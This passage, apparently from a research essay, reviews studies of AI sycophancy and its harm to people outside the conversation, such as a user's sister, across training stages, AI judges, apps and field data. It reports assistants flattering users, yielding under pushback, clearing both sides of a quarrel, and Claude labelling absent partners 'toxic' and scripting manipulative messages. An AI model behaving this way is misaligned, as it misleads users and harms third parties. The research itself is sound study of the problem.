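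Even the regret is mostly about the user. People were upset that a message didn't sound like them, or that they had lost a relationship because of it. The ex-partner's distress could affect the rating only if it affected the user, for example through an angry reply.

### Agreement can also help the other person

None of these studies measured what happened to the person outside the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured agreement, Cheng and colleagues measured how far replies protected the user's self-image, and Sharma and colleagues measured risks to the user's own beliefs and choices. Each measure is only a rough guide to the effect on third parties, and sometimes it suggests the opposite of the real effect.

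Suppose the user writes that she was too hard on her sister and ought to apologise. Agreeing with her helps the sister, while insisting that she did nothing wrong hurts the sister. Both replies would please some users, but only the first would raise the agreeability score. Similarly, an assistant that writes a user's entire apology to a colleague may weaken the user's judgment while giving the colleague what she needed to hear. We therefore can't infer how third parties fare from a positive agreeability gap unless we also know what the user said about them.

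Researchers could use existing data to test whether raters give weight to third parties. In another part of their study, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o label whether statements expressed a positive, neutral or negative attitude towards the other person. Researchers could add the same labels to the preference pairs that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, then compare unfounded claims that accuse a particular person with those that hurt nobody, such as a mistake about the height of a mountain. If raters give weight to third parties, they should reward agreement less when it supports an accusation. If they reward it as much or more, that would suggest that concern for the accused person has little effect on ratings.

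This analysis would take little work, but researchers would still have to infer the harm from the text. The sister might not mind a reply that looks unfair to her, and a reply that looks balanced might reveal something she had told the user in confidence.

### Asking both people

The studies above collected no ratings from the other party. In the simple comparison described earlier, one group rates the quarrel as the user and another rates it as the sister. A fuller version with real pairs of people could also show why their ratings differ.

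Researchers could recruit siblings, couples, flatmates or colleagues who have recently disagreed, and ask each person to write a private account of what happened. They would randomly choose one person from each pair to be the user. An assistant would see only the user's account and write two replies. The user would say which reply they preferred and how strongly, then rate how good each would be for them personally. The other person would rate how good each reply would be for them if the user followed it.

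These answers would make it possible to estimate the weight that users really give to the other person. For each quarrel, let U be the user's own rating of reply A minus their rating of reply B, and let S be the same difference in the other person's ratings. The strength of the user's preference for A can then be written as

preference for A = a · U + b · S

Fitting this equation to many quarrels gives a and b. The ratio b/a, which estimates λp in the earlier notation, is how much a point of benefit to the other person counts relative to a point of benefit to the user. A ratio near 1 would mean that users already count both people about equally, and one near 0 that the other person hardly matters to the rating.

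The ratio doesn't show whether users don't know about the harm or don't care about it. An experiment could separate the two by having a randomly chosen half of the users read the other person's account, and how that person expected each reply to affect them, before choosing. Asking the same users before and after reading it would be less reliable, since people like to appear consistent. Suppose the ratio were 0.15 for users who saw only their own side and 0.5 for those who saw both. If the second group saw nearly everything that mattered, λ would be about 0.5 and p about 0.3, and better information would solve much of the problem. If the ratio were 0.15 in both groups, showing users more would achieve little, and a developer would have to give weight to the other person's interests in some other way.

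To test the timing gap, the researchers would give each user one of the two replies at random and ask both people a month later how things had turned out. Their answers would also show whether the other person had predicted the effects correctly at the start.

The study would not need to be very large. Suppose the user prefers A and the other person prefers B in 20 per cent of quarrels, and the reverse happens in 10 per cent. A study of about 230 pairs of people would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that imbalance. Estimating the ratio accurately, or comparing colleagues with couples, would require more pairs.

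Some problems would remain however many people took part. A rating of seven out of ten may reflect a much bigger loss for one person than for another. The other person might exaggerate the harm of a reply that criticises them, and the user might exaggerate its benefits, so neither set of ratings can be taken as the truth about what would be best. Pairs who volunteer are probably still on speaking terms, so the sample would leave out many of the worst conflicts. Researchers also could not safely ask someone who fears their partner to show that partner their account of the relationship.

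Strangers could stand in for people who can't be recruited safely or at all. Some would read the user's account and others the other person's account, and all of them would rate the same two replies from the side they had read. To test language models, Cheng and colleagues have already had GPT-4o rewrite Reddit conflicts from the other person's side. Using such stories would make the experiment cheap, but the model would have to make up anything the original poster didn't know, such as that the poster's sister was having a bad week.

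## Which part of training makes assistants side with the user

Arena voters prefer agreeable answers, but that does not prove that ratings make assistants side with the user. An assistant might already do so before anyone rates its answers, or start only once a company puts it into an app. Better ratings would help the sister only to the extent that ratings cause this.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update from ChatGPT within days of releasing it in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

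In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two explanations of the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also confirmed that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec. A reader could conclude that the model flattered users more because they had rewarded flattery.

In the longer account, published on 2 May, ratings play a smaller part. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably made the shift larger.

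This can happen even if none of the existing signals changes. Say the main signal scores reply B one point above reply A, while users' thumbs put A two points above B. If the thumbs make up a fraction k of the total reward, B's lead is

(1 − k) · 1 − k · 2 = 1 − 3k

When k is 0.2, B leads by 0.4 points. Raising k to 0.4 puts A ahead by 0.2 points, and training starts to favour A. These numbers are invented to illustrate why the weight a developer gives to users' clicks can matter as much as what users click on.

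OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. User ratings were probably one cause of the flattery, but OpenAI did not describe retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away, so we don't know how large a cause they were.

Users' ratings also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company first gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and trusted the users. It therefore relied on users' approval both to partly train the model and to check it, and neither step included the views of a relative harmed by the advice. OpenAI's first proposed remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would help with the timing gap but would still leave the relative out.

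### Three open models, stage by stage

Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) instead tested three small models whose developers had released a copy after each major training stage: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, the models should become much more sycophantic at that stage.

The researchers used three tests. The first measures how often a model gives way when a user objects to a correct answer about maths or medicine. The second measures how often it agrees with a user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. The third, Cheng and colleagues' *ELEPHANT* test, measures social sycophancy.

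Scores did not jump after preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92 per cent of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged.

The results for social sycophancy follow the same pattern.

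| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 27 to 35 points, while preference training changed it by at most 4. Part of the rise from fine-tuning may come from models learning to answer questions at all. After pre-training alone, they often rambled or repeated themselves, and the table's first column counts only the minority of answers that were coherent.

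Each score in the table averages four rates, which obscures some results that matter more to third parties. Yang and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the person who wrote the post in every case. The next table shows how the models' answers changed from the end of supervised fine-tuning to the end of preference training.

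| Model | Validates the poster | Avoids clear guidance | Accepts the poster's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 61.4% → 51.7% | 73.0% → 69.2% | 89.0% → 90.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 74.0% → 87.6% | 65.8% → 83.9% | 87.7% → 70.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 55.6% → 51.1% | 67.2% → 82.8% | 92.5% → 91.0% |
| Human answers, for comparison | 6.7% | 4.2% | 64.6% |

Of the three models, OLMo 3 changed most. Preference training made it warmer and vaguer, but also much more likely to question the poster's version of events. The sister would probably accept that change, since a reply that sympathises with the user and then asks what happened is close to reply B. The result also fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that raters in preference data rewarded validation and indirect language but not acceptance of the user's framing. The other two models accepted the poster's framing about as often as before, so OLMo 3 may be an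 exception.

Straight after pre-training, before learning from any example answers or ratings, all three models accepted the poster's framing in about nine out of ten coherent answers. A model trained to continue text tends to keep the text's assumptions, and the user's message assumes that her sister was selfish.

In a further test, each model judged 1,591 conflicts twice, once as the original poster told the story and once as the other person might have told it. The researchers counted how often the model cleared both people, which meant siding with whoever was telling the story. After preference training, this rate rose from 81 to 88 per cent in OLMo 3 and from 97.5 to 99.4 per cent in Tülu 3, but fell from 71 to 47 per cent in SmolLM3. Tülu 3's rate may be weaker evidence of siding with the storyteller, because the model cleared almost everyone, including 99 per cent of the posters whom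 Reddit readers had blamed. It may have preferred one of the two permitted answers regardless of the story.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They recorded a model's internal activity when its answer agreed with a user's opinion and when it disagreed, and took the average difference as a "direction" for sycophancy. They then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated this direction. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and from preference training activated it about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised fine-tuning examples.

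This part of the study is less convincing because the measure may partly detect a pleasant tone. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring examples often had cheerful words and named people in them, and one of the highest-scoring datasets contains maths problems, such as how much Mr. Johnson will spend on taking his three children to the pool. Preferred answers did score slightly higher than rejected ones in all three models' preference data, so this data may push models a little towards agreement after they have already learned most of that tendency.

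### Who chose the answers and who wrote the examples

*Don't Blame The Preferences* can clear users of blame, as its title suggests, only if the models learned from users' preferences. SmolLM3's preference data came from Tülu 3's, and the name of one dataset suggests that it pairs answers from a large and a very small version of the Qwen model. A developer can label the larger model's answer as better without asking anyone. Lambert has also observed that no open model has come with fully open, documented human preference data, which makes it unlikely that these pairs mostly record the choices of live users.

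If AI judges or simple rules supplied most of the preference pairs, the study is good evidence about the kind of preference training used on small open models. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of training the same models on thumbs-up ratings from people in the middle of a family quarrel, as a company might do.

Human ratings could also have affected these models earlier, through supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models, which had already been through preference training, wrote a sizable share of the example answers. If users' approval had taught one of those larger models to write replies like A, a small model trained on its answers would learn to write them too. Tests of the small model would then trace the habit to supervised fine-tuning, even though it began with ratings.

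The human answers in the table above give some support to this idea. People validated a poster at fault about 7 per cent of the time, while the models did so in 56 to 74 per cent of cases after supervised fine-tuning. The models are unlikely to have learned this from ordinary forum replies. But developers may have deliberately picked warm examples, or told the commercial models to write them. If so, users' ratings would have had little influence on this behaviour.

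Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than human preferences. But example answers written for training can leave the sister out just as ratings can, because the person or program writing them is trying to help the user and has only her account.

### Choosing the best of 32 answers

Commercial developers don't release copies of their models after each stage of training, so researchers need another way to find out what the developers' preference training rewards. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to study this for Claude. An assistant writes N answers to one prompt, a preference model scores them, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the assistant, but raising N has much the same effect as training it harder on the scores, because the winning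 answer is chosen from more candidates.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to generate 3,600 conversations. They had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer each one ten times under instructions that encouraged it to take over the user's judgement, and kept the 360 prompts most likely to draw such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote up to 32 ordinary answers to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.5 labelled each answer as disempowering or not. If a user asked the assistant to decide who was right, a plain verdict counted as disempowering, but asking what mattered to the user did not.

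For comparison, Sharma and colleagues included one artificial preference model that avoided disempowering answers whenever possible and another that chose them whenever possible. These show how far selection could change the result. If half of all answers were disempowering and N was 8, the avoiding model would choose a disempowering answer for only about one in 256 prompts, when all eight answers were disempowering.

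When Anthropic's real preference model selected among answers, the rate of disempowering answers stayed near the starting rate, however many there were to choose from. This is informative because selecting from many answers magnifies a small preference. If half of the answers were disempowering and scored 0.36 points higher on average than the rest, and scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 32 answers would be disempowering about two-thirds of the time. The 0.36-point gap is the lead Arena voters gave to the more agreeable answer.

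Claude's users were less neutral. Their high approval of risky conversations, described earlier, held in every subject area, so topic alone is less likely to explain it. Something in Anthropic's data or instructions must have offset this tendency in raw user feedback, though the experiment can't show what.

The result may also be flat because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had finished its training before it wrote the answers. If Anthropic had trained it on scores from a similar preference model, its answers would already contain much of what that model rewards, and further selection would add little. The labels were unreliable too. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes judged two answers differently for no apparent reason, and such random mistakes would hide a weak preference.

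Even if the result is correct, the sister could still be harmed. If Claude had already learned from example answers to declare who was right in a quarrel, a neutral preference model would have left that habit in place.

### What an AI judge learns to reward

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether a well-meant rubric for an AI judge could teach an assistant to agree with its users. From a catalogue of 3,602 values that AI assistants had expressed in real conversations, they chose 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. These included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony.

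Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. Under the supportiveness rubric, an answer gained credit if it would "validate their views" and lost credit if it challenged the user's position. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". It protected harmony between the user and the assistant, but not between the user and other people, such as the sister left out of the family holiday.

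The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a method called group relative policy optimisation. For each prompt, the model writes several answers and the judge scores them. Training makes an answer more likely if it beats the group's average:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

If three answers score 8, 6 and 4, their advantages are about +1.2, 0 and −1.2, so training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. It compares only answers the model has written. If they all call the sister selfish, the judge has no fairer answer to reward, which may be one reason habits from supervised fine-tuning last.

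For each value, the researchers trained one copy of the model with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, they tested every copy on messages in which a user hoped the model would agree with a doubtful claim. The copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.88 per cent of the time, compared with 36.93 per cent for those trained to emphasise the opposites and 37.89 per cent with a neutral rubric.

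The gap was small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew steadily, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at almost 6 points. So an AI judge can push a model towards its users even when no user has rated the new answers.

The experiment doesn't show how common the effect is, because the researchers picked values likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The model agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time under every kind of rubric, and the choice of rubric changed that rate by only a few points.

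### The same model with a profile or in an app

An assistant can also become more agreeable after training. Many assistants now receive a short profile of the user, or parts of earlier conversations, with each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented people and compared each model's answers with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person.

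Placing the user's own profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Agreement rose in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. The increase shrank to 2.42 points when a long conversation about maths, science and coding separated the profile from the question.

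The researchers, who describe the experiment as a stress test, wrote each message to tempt the model into agreeing with that particular person, so a matching profile may have had more influence than it would in ordinary use. However, OpenAI also saw memory make GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

Profiles are a particular problem for third parties because they cover only the user's side. An assistant might remember that the user has driven her mother to hospital every week for two years, which may be true and relevant, but have no such record of what her sister has done. Each fact it remembers about the user can make her case look stronger. A profile could thus have an effect like the one feared from a separate reward model for each user, without any new training.

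The app itself may matter even more. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same r/AmITheAsshole posts to four assistants through both the consumer app and the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. They averaged their results across the same kinds of behaviour that Cheng and colleagues had measured.

| Assistant | Programming interface | Consumer app |
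|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four assistants were more sycophantic in the app than through the programming interface, by 10 to 18 points. The largest single difference was in the other direction, with DeepSeek clearing both people in the same conflict 82 per cent of the time through the programming interface and 43 per cent of the time in its app. ChatGPT did this about 24 points more often in the app.

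Apps often add hidden instructions, safety filters, memory or a system that passes questions to different versions of a model. Klem and Peters could not tell which of these was responsible. Training still matters, because it determines how a model responds to an instruction to be warm. Most studies of sycophancy use the programming interface, so they may underestimate how often ordinary users are told they are right. A company might help the sister by changing a few lines of hidden instructions, which is much quicker than collecting new ratings.

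### Retraining Claude on relationship advice

Anthropic has tried to reduce the problem through training. Its researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The rate was higher only in conversations about spirituality (38 per cent), which were less common.

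These rates are much lower than those in the Reddit tests because Anthropic's grader marked responses as sycophantic for excessive praise, giving way under pressure or other failures to be frank, but not for sympathy alone.

A common failure, and one directly relevant to the sister, was that Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Users also pushed back in 21 per cent of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15 per cent on other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9 per cent of the others. A user who answers reply B with "you don't know what she's like" therefore has a fair chance of getting something closer to reply A.

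The researchers turned these patterns into artificial training conversations, in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or gave Claude a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution. Like Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, this training used an AI judge with written criteria, but the company hoped it would make the model less sycophantic.

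Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, as if the earlier answers were their own. This makes it harder to change course, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other kinds of personal guidance, even though the new conversations were all about relationships.

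The halving was measured on this deliberately difficult test, so it doesn't mean that the 25 per cent rate in everyday use fell to 12.5 per cent. Anthropic also changed many other things between the two models and doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement. To find out whether it did, Anthropic would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the artificial conversations and one without. It has released newer models since, so the result doesn't describe how Claude behaves today.

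In one of the test conversations, a user asked whether their text messages had been anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 still said the messages were not clingy, but it gave a more accurate answer by pointing out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Using what the user has already revealed could also help the sister if the user had mentioned her hard week in passing, but not if the user had never heard about it.

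## What happens to the people around the user

An assistant that sides with its user harms the sister only if the user then behaves differently, for example by leaving her out of the holiday or never ringing to apologise. Most research measures what users think, feel and intend after talking to an AI, and some of it includes messages they later sent. The experiments described here did not include the other person's account of how things turned out, so they are only indirect evidence of harm.

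### Fewer apologies

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models approve of what users have done, then tested how that approval changes people's plans. The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek.

The researchers gave the models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the writer's behaviour 51 per cent of the time. The human rate for these posts is zero, but only because the researchers chose posts where readers agreed that the writer was wrong. Everyday requests for advice allow a fairer comparison. On those, the models' approval rate was 48 per cent higher than people's, counting only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model took a side in fewer than a third of cases.

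The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit readers had blamed the writer of each post, while GPT-4o had approved of the writer's actions. Participants saw a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the Reddit readers, but they weren't told the readers' verdict. They wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise, take the initiative to improve things or change their own behaviour.

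The third experiment was closer to real use. Each participant recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that the researchers had set up to either approve or disapprove of the participant's actions. The approving version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, after approval | Willingness to repair the conflict, after approval |
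|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real past conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The last row is the best guide to what might happen to the sister, and it shows the smallest effect, a fall of 10 per cent, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect may be small because people discussing their own lives know things that an AI doesn't, and may have made up their minds long ago. The conflicts were also mild. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the first version of their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, that they asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. The effect on a bitter family quarrel could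 be larger or smaller.

In the messages they wrote, 75 per cent of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 per cent after an approving one. This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it as a main test, but the difference is large. Whether a message contains an apology matters a good deal to the person waiting for it, such as the user's sister.

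Cheng and colleagues also found that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. In the earlier model of the quarrel, a user who received such a reply would see a smaller share of the effect on her sister. She might care about her sister as much as before but think about her less.

Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, much as Claude users gave more thumbs up to some risky conversations. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13 per cent more willing to return to the approving AI. Training on such ratings would therefore favour the approving replies, which led to fewer apologies.

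Neither changing the tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly affected their willingness to repair the conflict. The tone result supports the earlier suggestion that a developer could keep reply A's sympathy and still protect the sister, provided the reply did not also tell the user that she had done nothing wrong.

### Approval compared with what?

Each of these experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones. None had a neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as quiet approval. Without one, it is hard to tell how much the approving replies reduced apologies and how much the disapproving ones increased them.

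The published results fit two accounts, which differ in how many participants would have apologised without advice. If 70 per cent would have, approval deprived the other person of an apology in 20 cases out of 100, and criticism led to an extra apology in 5 out of 100. If 55 per cent would have, approval prevented 5 apologies and criticism added 20, and the main lesson would be that a critical assistant can do other people some good.

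In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to agree with users. For the neutral version, the model wrote an ordinary reply, and a second pass removed any validating language. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, they tested whether the agreeable version made users think worse of the other person in a conflict. After one conversation, users of the agreeable AI blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral AI did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

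This is the strongest evidence against the claim that flattery harms people like the sister. If the researchers split the participants evenly between the two versions, the experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. It is also a better comparison for the choice between replies A and B, because reply B asks what reason the user's sister gave and doesn't condemn the user, so it is closer to the neutral AI than to the disapproving one. The sister might therefore lose less from reply A than the results in *Science* suggest.

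However, a user may understand why her sister is upset, and not blame her, but still be unwilling to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues also analysed the advice in their longer study, described below. They found that the agreeable AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than that of the other versions, and that its users were more inclined to act on it. So an agreeable AI might change how users treat other people without making users think worse of them.

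The experiments in *Science* show that people are less willing to make amends after approval than after criticism. They don't establish that approval leaves the other person worse off than a balanced reply would, or than no reply at all. An experiment could settle this by giving one group an approving reply, one a neutral reply, one a critical reply and one no reply, and then asking everyone to write to the other person.

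### When both sisters ask the same assistant

The sister may also use the assistant. Suppose she tells it that evening that she had a dreadful week and couldn't help with the move, and that the user shouted at her over the phone. If the assistant tells each sister that she did nothing wrong, both will go into their next conversation expecting an apology.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues used the two-sided test described earlier to measure how often this would happen in 11 models. Reddit readers had judged that the original writer was not in the wrong in all 1,591 conflicts, and GPT-4o had written the other person's version. The models could answer only that the writer was or was not in the wrong.

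In one conflict, a daughter had refused to help her mother after the mother told her, "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asked whether she had been wrong to say this and to call her daughter young and stupid during an argument about birth control. GPT-4o told each of them she was not in the wrong. Gemini told the daughter the same, but told the mother she was in the wrong.

| Model | Conflicts in which it cleared both people |
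|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% |
| Average of all 11 models | 48% |

The differences between models matter more than the average, because they show that siding with whoever is speaking isn't an unavoidable result of how companies train assistants. Claude and Gemini cleared both people less than a quarter as often as the smallest Llama model did. When the models could answer freely, they sympathised with both people in 60 per cent of conflicts and accepted both people's framing in 76 per cent. Sympathy for both sisters may be fair, since both could be hurt. Accepting both framings is harder to defend, because the two accounts often can't both be right.

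The test may exaggerate the problem. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so they could not say that both people were partly to blame. The researchers also assumed that whoever was at fault in the original story was still at fault in the rewritten one. But GPT-4o may have made some wrongdoers look better than they were, and a judge who hears different facts can reasonably reach a different verdict. In that case, the model's mistake would be giving a firm verdict after hearing only one side.

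These models are now old, but Klem and Peters, whose comparison of apps and programming interfaces is described above, repeated the test on 1,000 of the conflicts with newer models. They gave each app every story three times and got the same result each time in 91 per cent of cases, so random variation explains little of the results. In one conflict, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone to a sports bar without making dinner. An assistant that tells both people they did nothing wrong would assure the child that the anger was fair and the mother that she had earned her night out.

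Reasoning at length before answering may also reduce this behaviour. Wang reports less of it in DeepSeek R1, which reasons this way, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project that extended the test. Longer conversations may make the behaviour more common. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash about romantic problems and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" Both models accepted the user's assumptions more often in their second answer. This evidence is weaker because the automatic graders often disagreed with the researchers about what counted as acceptance.

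A rough calculation shows why flattering both people in a quarrel might do more harm than flattering one. Suppose each sister decides independently whether to apologise, at the rates in the messages described above. If both hear criticism, each apologises with probability 0.75, and the chance that neither does is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 per cent. If both hear approval, that chance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. In real quarrels the two decisions are not independent, since one apology often prompts another, but that would only make a first apology more valuable.

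### Three weeks with an agreeable AI

An assistant can also affect the people a user would otherwise have turned to, such as a friend who might have listened to the story and then asked what the sister had said. Ibrahim and colleagues studied users' relationships with such people in five experiments with 3,075 participants.

In the first experiment, participants who were asked about a personal problem valued care and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Yet in the second, an agreeable AI provided more of both than a neutral one. In the third, 592 people discussed a problem with one of these AIs and then thought about raising it with a partner, friend or relative. Those who had used the agreeable AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

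These effects were small. Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.18 for expected effort and 0.26 for having talked enough. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

In the fourth experiment, which lasted three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations on topics they chose from a list, which focused on doubtful decisions where careless approval could do damage, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

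| Outcome after using the agreeable AI | Compared with the neutral AI |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference (d = −0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference (d = −0.08) |
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 (d = 0.19) |

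The drop in satisfaction is real but small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who used the agreeable AI would be less satisfied about 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The researchers registered this measure in advance, but only as an exploratory one. The comparison is between two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether the participants ended up less satisfied than people who used no AI.

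Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction dropped because users compared their friends and family with the AI, not because friends and family had become less understanding. Users of the neutral AI felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. Among users of the agreeable AI, that gap was only 0.13 points, and the smaller gap accounted for about two-fifths of the drop in satisfaction.

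The effect on the friends is harder to judge. They saw as much of the user as before. Some may have enjoyed her company less because she was less pleased to see them, while others may have been glad not to hear about the sister again. The sister could lose more, because if the user feels she has already talked about the quarrel enough, she is less likely to raise it with someone who knows both sisters and can object.

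In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three versions of the AI, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one. They chose it mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them, not because they thought its advice was more useful. Letting users choose a style would therefore leave the people around many of them unprotected, though nearly half of the participants preferred an AI that was neutral or challenged them.

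### Verdicts and scripts in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied how Claude behaved in 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, rather than in experiments where researchers choose how the AI behaves. Their study, cited earlier for its evidence about ratings, also shows what Claude told some users about other people.

In the most serious cases, Claude judged people it had never heard from. It called romantic partners "toxic", "manipulative" or "cowardly" and told users to leave or block them. Users asked questions such as "does he love me" and "is this manipulation", often over dozens of messages, and rarely disagreed with the answers. Some ended relationships as a direct result. In other conversations, Claude praised aggressive plans against neighbours, relatives or business opponents, calling one tactic a "kill shot".

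Claude also wrote messages for users to send. In one group of conversations, it wrote romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and told users to wait three or four hours before sending them. Some of its advice covered manipulation tactics and steps towards physical intimacy. The person receiving such messages believes they are getting to know the user, but is partly responding to Claude's strategy. This harm would never show up in the user's satisfaction, because the user is happier when the strategy works better.

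Users may notice when the strategy fails, as with the regretted messages mentioned earlier, which came from a group of about 50 cases. In another group of about 50, users came to believe false stories, including conspiracies and romantic interests' hidden feelings for them. Some then sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and most showed no regret because they still believed the story. A relative whom the user wrongly accuses of spying suffers even if the user never learns the truth.

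Severe cases of each kind were rare, occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand but more than one in ten thousand. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 severe cases of each kind daily.

The counts are a poor measure of harm to third parties, because Sharma and colleagues were studying harm to users. They removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because an assistant should not empower those users anyway. That made sense for their study, but it means the figures leave out anyone who openly asked for help tormenting an ex-partner. The figures also include some verdicts that were probably right. If a partner really was abusive, saying so plainly may have protected the user and any children in the home. Outsiders can't check how fair a given verdict was, because the published descriptions are summaries that a language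 model wrote about groups of conversations.

Since then Anthropic has retrained Claude on relationship advice, and newer models may behave differently.

### Colleagues

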